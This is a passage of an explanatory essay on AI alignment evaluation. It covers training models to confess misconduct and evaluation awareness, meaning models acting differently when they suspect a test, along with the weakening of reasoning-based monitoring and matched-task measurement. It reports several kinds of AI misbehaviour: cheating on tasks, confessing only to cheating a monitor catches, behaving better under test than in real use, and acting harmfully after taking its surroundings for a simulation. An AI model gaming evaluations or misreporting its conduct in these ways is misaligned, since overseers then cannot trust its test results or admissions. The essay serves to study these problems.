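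When a model is trained to admit misconduct afterwards, the behaviour it reports can no longer change. But if a developer lowers the model's reward whenever it confesses to cheating, training will favour cheating without confessing. The developer would have to reward accurate admissions separately from the result of the task, and would need independent evidence of which admissions are accurate. If that evidence comes from a monitor that misses some cheating, the model could learn to confess only to what the monitor catches. The institute's results show that leading models still need such checks.

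### When the model suspects a test

Behaviour tests can mislead too, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being evaluated. Developers can also monitor models in real use, typically by having another model review their actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

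A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. In its audits, Anthropic tried to count the cases where the suspicion affected behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it improved or worsened. This is a good objection, because 43% could mean that nearly half of the good behaviour was put on for the test, or that the model often reasoned about the test and then did what it would otherwise have done for a different reason.

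A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, like an applicant filling in an integrity questionnaire, or worse, so a test can overstate or understate its good behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed and respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about what the tests were for seem to explain part of the difference. The Mythos 5 incident suggests one way this could happen, since a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may conclude that a harmful act there hurts nobody.

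Researchers can measure the effect directly with matched tasks. They give a model the same task in two separate conversations and change one detail, such as whether the instructions mention an audit. If the model reports an accounting error more often when they do, the mention of the audit is the reason. This method doesn't require the model to describe itself or give a neutral statement of its beliefs. But it works less well if the model already treats most ordinary-looking tasks as tests. If it does so for 90 of 100 tasks, telling it that it is being tested can make a difference in only the other 10. Finding no difference between the two versions would then be poor evidence that the model behaves the same way when it treats a task as real.

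Comparisons with real use avoid that problem, and they give some reason to keep running behaviour tests. OpenAI found that models that scored better on tests still tended to behave better in real use, even though the tests misestimated how much the models misbehaved. For someone choosing between two models, the ranking matters more than the level, and the self-reports that Contreras collected barely predicted the ranking. The tests' advantage may not last, because OpenAI expects more capable models to recognise as artificial some environments that looked realistic to earlier ones. Developers will therefore have to keep checking their tests against what models do in real use.
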